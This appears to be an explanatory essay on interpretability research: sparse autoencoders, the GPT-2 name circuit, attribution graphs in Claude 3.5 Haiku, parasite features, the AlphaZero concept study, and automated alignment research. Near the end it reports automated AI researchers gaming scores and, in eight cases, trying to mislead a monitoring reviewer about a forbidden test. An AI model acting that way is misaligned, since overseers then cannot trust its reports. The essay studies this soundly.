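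Some of the disagreement may be harmless. Lan and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that different SAEs' features cover similar regions of a network's activity even when the individual features differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to the SAE's copy of that activity or to predictions. If so, two SAEs may describe the same activity with different sets of directions. Even then, a single feature and its label would be partly the product of a random choice.

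### When the wording changes

A reader who relies on feature labels also needs them to stay much the same when a sentence is reworded without a change of meaning. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 strongest features at a word before and after a rewording. In a minor paraphrase, a synonym replaces one earlier word. In a major one, a language model rewrites the sentence. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of 20 that share 10 features overlap by 10/30, or 0.33. These are the averages across layers for SAEs:

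| Language model | Minor paraphrase | Major paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.13 means that about 5 of the 20 features remain, and an overlap of 0.78 means that about 17 or 18 remain. These are close to worst cases, because Ladner and Althoff chose words with many meanings and used a search program to find the point with the least overlap within a range that covers the activity of all the paraphrases. That point may not correspond to any actual sentence.

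The language model may also cause some of the low overlap. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful list of features should change too, so low overlap alone cannot show whether the SAE or the model is unstable.

### What researchers have done in reply

Better training addresses some of these faults. Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better, and some researchers train two TopK SAEs together and push their features to agree. Others oversample text on rare subjects, which might help with the uncommon features that SAEs missed in the artificial tests. Korznikov and colleagues suggest using their randomized versions as a baseline that a new type of SAE must clearly beat before its scores count as evidence of real features.

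Causal tests, in which a researcher changes a feature's value, are a stricter check on a feature than a good label. They still need care because the SAE's copy of the network's activity is imperfect. In the loan example, the home-owner with a guarantor had the activity (0, 1), but the SAE's copy was (0.5, 0.5). Replacing the activity with this copy could change the network's decision before the researcher edits any feature. The researcher can avoid this by keeping the original activity and adding only the change that the edit makes to the copy.

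An edit can also change the output through a pathway that the network never uses, as Makelov and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. Suppose unit P is 1 for home-owners and 0 for others, but the output ignores it. Unit Q is always 0, but the output would respond to it. A researcher proposes that the direction (1, 1) represents home ownership. A home-owner's activity, (1, 0), has a component of (0.5, 0.5) along that direction, and a non-owner's activity, (0, 0), has none. Adding that component to a non-owner's activity raises Q to 0.5 and changes the output. The edit succeeds even though home ownership has no effect on the output in the unedited network. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask for further evidence before anyone claims a mechanism, including edits of the same size in other directions and tests of other pathways.

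The remaining reply is to use SAEs for work that needs neither a complete dictionary nor a faithful one. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that researchers should use SAEs "to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". For example, a bank might run 10,000 loan letters through a language model and find that a feature labelled "mentions of a recent move" is more often active in the letters of people who later default. The bank can check this by marking recent moves in a fresh set of letters and comparing default rates. If the pattern holds, it does not matter whether another SAE would have found that feature, or whether the language model uses it. The asthma rule was useful in the same way, because it was surprising and people could investigate it.

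This does not help an auditor who wants to show that a model lacks some dangerous concept. Some researchers had hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a model, so that an auditor could check, for instance, that it will never lie. For that purpose a missing feature matters as much as a wrong one, and each of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs lacked readable features that another had found. Researchers disagree about whether a complete list is worth aiming for.

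## Circuits in language models: from readable parts to a whole behaviour

A feature's label describes the activity at one point in a network, not how the network gets from its input to its output. To explain that, researchers look for circuits, the subsets of parts and connections that carry out one behaviour. A circuit in which every part has a named role looks much like Shapiro's chess trees, with their named questions. But Shapiro's trees were the whole program, whereas a circuit is a claim about part of a much larger network, so researchers also have to show that the parts they named account for the behaviour.

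### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Most English speakers would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The missing name is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out much of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, does this task. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still test new methods on the task, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

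GPT-2 small is a transformer, like most language models, and alternates two kinds of layer. In an attention layer, several attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each head selects the tokens it reads from in its own way. A dense layer of units, called an MLP, then processes each token separately. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the answer with its contribution on the same sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" changed sharply, the head mattered, and they went on to look for the heads that influenced it. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

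| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record at "went" that "John" came just before it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use this record to find where the name occurred earlier |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", find the earlier "John" directly |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John", the subject |
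| Name movers | Read the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they read |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

Together these roles form a method that anyone can follow: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues also checked some of the labels separately. They calculated what each name mover would output if it read a single name, and that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

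### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Wang and colleagues measured how far the right name's score exceeded the wrong one's. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

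They tested the circuit on three criteria. The first, faithfulness, requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the whole model. They disabled every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average output over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name should come next but not which name. The difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Faithfulness in this sense is close to what the work on extracted trees called fidelity, because both compare outputs.

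A faithful circuit can still be missing parts. When the researchers disabled all the name movers in the full model, the difference fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. Similarly, a loan application with two acceptable guarantors is still approved if it loses either one. The second criterion, completeness, is meant to catch such omissions. It requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike when researchers disable any set of the circuit's heads in both.

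The 26 heads have 2^26 subsets, about 67 million, which is too many to try. Random sets and whole groups of heads produced only small gaps between the circuit and the model. But a program that chose heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the difference between the working model and one that guesses. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers usually could not interpret them. So the roles explained what happened when a whole group failed, but not these irregular failures.

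The third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to affect the result, at least when some other heads are disabled. Each head passed, though some changed the result by only about 1%. The researchers also built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the more complete one.

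Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as 1.1% of the model, but this figure counts each head separately at every token position. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which the researchers left switched on. The model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

The circuit also helped Wang and colleagues predict mistakes. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. So they inserted an extra sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence in which John hands something over. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They concede that somebody could have found these examples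 without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads read the second "Mary" too, which their original analysis did not cover.

### How the test changes the score

The 87% comes from one particular way of disabling heads. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Scores fell when they replaced a head's output with its output on one other sentence instead of an average, or when they disabled heads at every token position instead of only where the circuit did not need them. Scores rose when they disabled individual connections instead of whole heads. The combination that best matched the original claim about the circuit gave a median well over 100%, and some other combinations gave scores below zero.

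A score below zero means that the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one. A score above 100% means that it favours the right name by a larger margin than the full model does, perhaps because it leaves out parts that work against the answer. A score of 120% is no better than one of 80%, because an accurate description has to reproduce the full model's margin.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's score differences on two sentences are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.75, or 91%. Calculating each percentage first gives 80% and 200%, which average to 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues looked at individual sentences, they found that the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent on a few and failed to match the model on many others. Its good average therefore came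 partly from errors that cancelled out.

Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features have the same problem. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for sentences whose grammar is ambiguous at first. One circuit produced 3.48 times the full model's score difference, and another produced only 0.07 times. These ratios moved slowly and unevenly towards 1 as the researchers added features.

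Miller and colleagues traced part of the problem to what researchers mean by the task. They studied a tiny transformer built from a known program instead of trained. At each character, it calculates what share of the earlier characters were "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. Replacing the activity on this connection with activity from another text changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the activity to zero makes the model lose track of position and fail, so the connection seems essential. Both results are correct, but they define different circuits for the same program. Similarly, a researcher who wants to include the mechanism by which GPT-2 small decides to output a name at all should replace activity with zero, while one who only wants to know how it chooses between names should replace it with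 averages.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are coarse parts, and one head may do unrelated jobs in different texts. Researchers at Anthropic published a method that traces features instead of heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

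The first step is to train a readable stand-in for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activity at a single point. Each feature in the cross-layer version reads from one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The stand-in for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 of them active at each token.

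Swapping the MLPs for this stand-in gives a replacement model. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or was more than 80% confident on, so easy matches did not raise the figure.

The researchers then correct the replacement for a single prompt by adding an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP's output and the stand-in's. They also keep each attention head attending to the same tokens as in the original run. The corrected model produces exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but only because of the error terms, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

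With these parts fixed, each feature's total input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and error terms. Each contribution is an edge in the attribution graph, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

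For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin. To check the step through Texas, the researchers switched off the Texas features in the original model and switched on the California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento".

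### What the error terms and the pruning hold

Error terms can't be interpreted, so Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of each graph depends on them. Their completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or words instead of error terms. Their replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that traces back to words of the prompt instead of error terms. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so error terms supplied about a fifth of the inputs to important nodes and were the source of 39% of the influence on the answer. The replacement score is lower because losses accumulate. If a fifth of the influence leads to error terms at each step, 64% remains after two steps and 51% after three.

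Pruning removes more. This table shows one graph at four settings, with the pruned parts counted as errors:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning a graph reduces its size but also its measured accuracy, so the researcher has to choose a compromise. Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The published diagrams are simpler still, because they show only the groups of nodes that the researchers found most interesting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that recognize a maths problem.

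Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They publish the successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the researchers were judging their own explanations, their estimate is closer to the neurologists' ratings of the dementia rules than to a test of whether people could predict the model's behaviour.

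The graphs also leave out why attention heads read from one token and not another. When Haiku had to give the opposite of "small", a crucial step from the idea of an opposite to the idea of large seemed to work by changing where the heads read, so the graph could not show it.

To check the mechanisms more generally, Ameisen and colleagues disabled features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a long chain of steps in a graph is less certain than a short one.

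### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

The traced calculation instead used two paths. One worked with rough sizes, so that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gave a sum near 92. The other handled the last digits, and its features responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and favoured answers ending in 5. Together, the paths are enough to determine the answer, because if the first narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5. Haiku seems to have memorized the addition table for single digits, as people do, but the graph showed no step in which it carried a 1.

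Changes to the original model support this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the rough path's input features did not affect the last-digit path. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

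Haiku's account of its method is plausible, and anyone can apply it. It also has perfect fidelity on every sum that Haiku gets right, since the school method gives the same answer. But it does not describe the calculation that the researchers traced. They explain that the model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process, which did not require it to learn to report its own steps.

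The model also uses parts of this circuit outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who had labelled the feature from sums alone would have understood its role in 36 + 59 but would not have expected it in a list of references.

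An attribution graph covers one prompt, just as a path through a decision tree covers one case. To see how features interact on all prompts, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the fixed weights between them. Many of the strongest weights made no sense, because millions of features share the same space, so even features that are never active together have weights between them. The researchers could describe addition as a whole only after narrowing the analysis to features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which made most of the connections interpretable.

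### Training a network to have few connections

A laboratory can train a network to be easier to read from the start, instead of building a readable stand-in for a finished one. Barez and colleagues call this interpretability by design. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried it with weight-sparse transformers, which are trained so that most of their weights are exactly zero. A training program can do this by keeping only the largest weights after each step and setting the rest to zero.

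Ordinary training does not favour one unit per concept, but limiting each unit to a few connections encourages it, because a concept spread over several units takes more connections to read. In the earlier loan network, the output needed two connections to read home ownership from A + B, but it would need only one if a single unit represented home ownership.

Gao and colleagues found that circuits for simple tasks had far fewer edges in weight-sparse networks than in ordinary ones, but the sparse networks were somewhat less capable. The pneumonia researchers had faced a similar choice between readability and performance. A circuit in a weight-sparse network is part of the network itself, so it needs no error terms to account for a stand-in model's mistakes. But it explains only that network, and a company may prefer to use a denser one that works better.

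The edge count shows how much a person has to trace, but like other measures of size, it is an imperfect proxy for how hard a circuit is to understand. In the alien experiment, new concepts slowed readers far more than extra rules did, so ten edges between unfamiliar concepts might be harder to follow than fifty between familiar ones. Short circuits for single tasks can also add up to a long account of the network. If a network had 10,000 behaviours with 50 edges each, a person could check any one of them, but the full account could contain up to 500,000 edges. The number of edges a circuit needs also depends partly on how the researcher disables the rest of the network, as the tiny transformer showed.

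### Several algorithms for one network

Even if a circuit passes every test, another circuit or algorithm might pass them too. In the earlier tomato network, lowering the threshold made each hidden unit sufficient on its own. A researcher could then present either unit as a perfectly faithful circuit, although the network adds up both.

The same can happen with a stricter test called causal abstraction, which compares a network with an algorithm that has a named intermediate step. The researcher runs both on two inputs, copies the value of that step from one run into the other, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's does. If it always does, the network counts as carrying out the algorithm. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that more than one explanation can pass this test.

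For example, a network might hold three numbers in three units and add them all at once. One researcher proposes that it adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal and then adds the third. On the input 3, 4, 5, the network outputs 12. The researcher replaces the first two units with their values from the input 10, 20, 30, and the output becomes 10 + 20 + 5 = 35. The proposed algorithm gives the same result when its subtotal changes from 7 to 30. A second researcher proposes that the network adds the last two numbers first. Replacing the last two units gives 3 + 20 + 30 = 53, and this algorithm also gives 53 when its subtotal changes from 9 to 50. Both algorithms will pass every such test, but the network never calculates either subtotal.

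Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Either algorithm predicts the network's answers, including its answers after these edits, but neither would help someone find the subtotal inside the network and read it.

### Edits through unused pathways

Edits can also make a network appear to follow an algorithm that it does not follow. In the earlier example from Makelov and colleagues, the edit switched on a unit that was otherwise always zero. Sutter and colleagues show that an edit can create this false appearance even when it relies only on what the network normally uses.

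One example uses a rule that no English speaker follows, in which verbs are singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones. In a simplified version, unit G is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, but does not affect the network's choice of verb. Unit V is positive for plural subjects, which produces "are", and negative for singular ones, which produces "is". "The man" gives G = −1 and V = −1, and "the woman" gives G = 1 and V = −1.

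A researcher can describe the same activity with two other numbers, Z = G and W = V − G. No information is lost, because G = Z and V = Z + W. For "the man", Z is −1 and W is 0. Suppose the researcher copies Z = 1 from "the woman" and keeps W at 0. Converting back gives G = 1 and V = 1, so the network outputs "are". The edit makes the subject's gender appear to determine the verb, although it doesn't in the unedited network. This happens because W mixes gender with number, so changing Z while holding W fixed also changes V.

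Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for a feature that joins a direction that separates the inputs to another that steers the output, although the network does not connect the two. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a suitable change of description always exists, even if the two directions are unrelated. They trained a program to find one in the language model Pythia for the rule about gender and verbs.

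Nobody would believe that rule, so the mistake would do little harm. But in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B they found another parasite feature, this one for carrying the 1. A published benchmark had proposed carrying as a plausible step in how models add. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model stores a "carry" value, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The usual form of this test had failed to find such a value, but a slightly more flexible form found one that worked.

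The researchers then removed the two dimensions containing this value from the model's activity. Accuracy on two-digit sums was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% both for the untouched model and after removing two random dimensions. Swapping the supposed carry value could change the answers, but the model added almost as well without it. A researcher who had only done the swap would have concluded that Llama used the method Haiku had wrongly described as its own.

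### The case for circuits

Researchers who use such edits have answered some of these criticisms. Replying to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued that an edit is not misleading just because it partly changes something that later layers ignore. Suppose an earlier layer records home ownership by setting both P and Q to 1, and the output depends only on Q. The network then stores home ownership along the direction (1, 1), even though P has no effect on the answer. Sutter and colleagues reply that their case is different, because their two directions carry unrelated facts.

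They also offer a way to tell real features from parasite features. For a real feature, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, ordinary sentences already produce activity in the region where the network gives the matching output. For the parasite features, the activity from both kinds of ordinary input lay together in a region where the edit changed nothing, and only the edit moved it out. Sutter and colleagues are more cautious about switching features off, since other parts of a model may compensate, as the backup name movers did. If switching off a feature reduces accuracy only slightly, that is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use it.

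Lindsey and colleagues treat attribution graphs as hypotheses to test on the original model. They rely most on changes in the model's final output, because their editing method guarantees that some effects on earlier features will agree with the graph. Other groups can also check the work using the tracing tools Anthropic released. Neuronpedia published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

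Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) conclude in *Unboxing the Black Box* that work on features and circuits supplies valuable pieces but not a holistic understanding. Lindsey and colleagues also claim less than a full account of the model. They present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts, and a missing piece elsewhere does not refute that. For instance, they found that Haiku sometimes activates features for a rhyming word before it starts the line that will end with that word. Changing those features changed the line, which is good evidence that the model had planned it. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word, and the graphs could not show which.

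## How neural networks differ from trees and rule sets

Doctors and chess players could read an entire rule list or set of trees, even when they struggled to use it. Nobody has read an entire language model, so researchers study these models through labels, graphs and experiments. Some findings about trees and rules therefore apply more strongly to neural networks, and others less strongly.

### An explanation with errors of its own

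A clerk who reads a bank's decision tree is reading the model that makes the decisions. A tree extracted from a neural network, a sparse autoencoder or an attribution graph is a second model, which can misrepresent the network.

A reviewer who finds an explanation of a bank's loan network convincing can be mistaken in two ways. The explanation may misdescribe what the network does, or it may correctly describe the network's reliance on a pattern that won't hold for next year's applicants. The neurologists who rated the dementia rules could make only the second mistake, because the rules they read were the model. The old warning about expert approval therefore applies more strongly to networks.

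Neural networks are also harder to repair than trees or logistic regressions. Shapiro corrected his last 15 errors by changing his trees, and the pneumonia researchers could change the weight for asthma in their logistic regression. Correcting a tree that TREPAN extracted from a network doesn't change the network. An engineer has to retrain or edit the network, extract a new tree, and work out which differences between the two trees come from the repair and which from the extraction.

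A short explanation of a neural network also proves less than a short decision tree does, because the parts a researcher prunes from an attribution graph keep working in the network, while a branch pruned by C4.5 no longer affects decisions. Weight-sparse networks, whose circuits need no stand-in model, are closer to trees in this respect.

### Experiments on the model itself

Researchers can look at everything inside a neural network, although people often call these networks black boxes. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation and know the exact rule by which training changes the weights. On this view, neural networks are hard to understand because they are complex.

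Medical researchers in the pneumonia project could not send half of their asthma patients home to see how many would die, but someone who studies a network can run it twice on the same text, with one feature switched off the second time and everything else unchanged. Testing 1,000 features on 1,000 texts this way takes about a million runs, which is a lot of computation but harms nobody.

The older researchers used only part of this freedom. TREPAN ran its network on as many invented examples as it needed but changed only the inputs. Researchers had little reason to experiment on an ordinary tree, since anyone could read its calculation.

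The old lesson about approval is weaker when researchers can test a plausible explanation with experiments. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was plausible, but Lindsey and colleagues traced a different calculation and tested it by changing features. Such experiments can also mislead, as the earlier cases of backup heads and parasite features show.

An experiment on a network also can't show whether the network is right. If researchers in the 1990s had proved that the pneumonia network lowered its risk estimate for patients with asthma, they would still have needed doctors to explain why those patients had survived.

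### Concepts that nobody supplied

Shapiro's program could only use questions that he or an expert had written. A network forms its own concepts during training, and people try to name them afterwards. These names are therefore less reliable than Shapiro's, but a network may contain concepts that no expert would have thought to supply.

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that researchers can still accurately calculate the values of many human chess concepts from its internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts people did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

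AlphaZero chooses a move by searching ahead through many lines of play. The researchers took a line it chose and a line it rejected, and used a program to find a direction along which the network's activity was at least as high at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the rejected one. Suppose two units have the values (3, 1) and then (4, 0) along the chosen line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 2) along the rejected line. The first unit separates the lines, because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2. The second unit fails at the second step, where 0 is less than 2. The program also favored directions that used few units.

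Many of the directions were useless, for example because they fitted only one position. To filter them, the researchers looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that disagreed with the final one on more than 80% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction better from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both steps.

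Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. In the first phase, each tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any concept in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

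| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, performance rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But by the usual formula, eight rises and two falls with that average cannot give a standard error below about 0.3. With an error of about 0.3, the gain is still more than twice its error, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

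The larger uncertainty is why the grandmasters improved. None of them studied AlphaZero's play without the selected concepts, so we can't tell whether they learned those concepts or just learned to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, note that the later puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and call the result a proof of concept. They did have a comparison for earlier versions of AlphaZero, which improved less when trained on random positions than on positions chosen to illustrate a concept. So the evidence that the concepts themselves can be taught is stronger for machines than for people.

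In one of their puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, so that Black would attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn on h6. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

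The grandmaster study comes closer than most interpretability research to testing Michie's ultra-strong criterion on a neural network, because it measured what people could do afterwards, though it had no comparison group. The players seem to have improved at using concepts that even the researchers found hard to put into words. An SAE label, by contrast, describes a concept in words without showing that anyone can use it.

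So experts don't have to supply every concept in advance, which weakens Shapiro's case for building a model from their vocabulary. It is unclear how far this extends, because the players were in the top 0.004% of rated players in the world and had spent their lives learning from puzzles like these.

### When software does the reading

The stand-in model for Haiku has 30 million features. At ten seconds per label, one person would need more than 83,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work, to read them all, not counting the connections between features. Examining a whole frontier model will therefore require software to do most of the work.

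Size matters less when software analyzes the model. Solver programs found minimal sufficient reasons in rule lists almost instantly, and a program could also search all the exact rules for the income network. The limits of human readers then apply to the software's output.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much research an AI system can do alone. Working with Anthropic, they built automated researchers from its Claude Opus 4.8 model to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open language models, including deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). For each kind, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

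The score combined three to five public tests. For each test, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these percentages, so neglecting one test lowered the score sharply. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps would score 32%, although the ordinary average is 55%. A separate check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

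The top-ranked method improved on the untrained model for all ten behaviours on a test that the automated researchers never saw. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always did better in conversations that another program designed to provoke the bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours each. The automated researchers beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not revise their proposals after seeing results. The winning automated method was also the best of roughly 150, and picking the best of many favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues therefore do not present the comparison as a direct contest.

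Software could train a model to deceive or flatter its users less without anyone first explaining why the model behaved that way. The automated researchers did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own starting point as in 30 further runs where they started from a human proposal. But all 60 runs drew on literature written by people. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed an approach from 2023. On jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into harmful answers, the methods included editing a direction in the model's activity that controls refusal, which interpretability researchers had identified in 2024. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from one run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. People had also chosen the behaviours, selected the tests and set the rules.

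The experiment shows that software can sometimes repair a network's behaviour without anyone understanding the network. It provides little evidence about whether software can explain a network correctly, because a benchmark can score a repaired model, but no benchmark lists the true explanations of a language model's activity.

Chen and colleagues tested one kind of explanation. Before training, each automated researcher had to describe its method in a short paper, and a monitoring program rejected the method if the code did something materially different. Even so, they later found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these reran an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, but in eight cases the automated researcher tried to mislead the reviewer. One planned to use material that resembled a forbidden test and wrote, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of these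 eight attempts reached the top three, but they involved software writing explanations to seem plausible, which C4.5 never did.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a more general danger in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They assume the software is trying to help rather than sabotage the research. But much safety research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to judge, so the software's work could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor other programs notice. Developers would then be confident that a dangerous system was safe.

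For example, suppose software writes 10,000 explanations of a network's features, and 500 are convincing but false. Reviewers who read 200 of them may accept every one. If they instead test a random 200 by experiment, about ten should fail, which lets them estimate how many of the rest are false. This estimate covers only errors that the experiment can detect. Automation thus weakens the old findings about size but makes the finding about expert approval more important, because people have to judge a great deal of persuasive text.

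### The dispute over aims

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic, ambitious and automated interpretability as separate research orientations, each with its own goals and trade-offs. Proponents of the three disagree about how much understanding people need and whether they can get it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. She reasoned that an explanation that always agreed with the network would make the network unnecessary, while one that sometimes disagrees is wrong in cases that a judge or doctor cannot identify. She added that readable models are often about as accurate when the input consists of meaningful facts, such as age or number of previous arrests.

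The history of trees considerably supports her view. Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees were only 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks they imitated, so a hospital might reasonably have used the tree to make the decisions. The dementia researchers removed every implausible condition without losing accuracy. But the pneumonia network performed much better than logistic regression, and in the apartment study people corrected fewer of a model's mistakes when they could see its weights. Choosing a readable model removes any mismatch between the explanation and the model, but somebody still has to test whether its readers catch bad decisions.

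Rudin's advice is also limited in scope. A short rule list can decide whether to approve a loan, but no known rule list can translate a letter or write software. The Google DeepMind interpretability team saw some progress on networks designed to be readable, but no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for frontier models.

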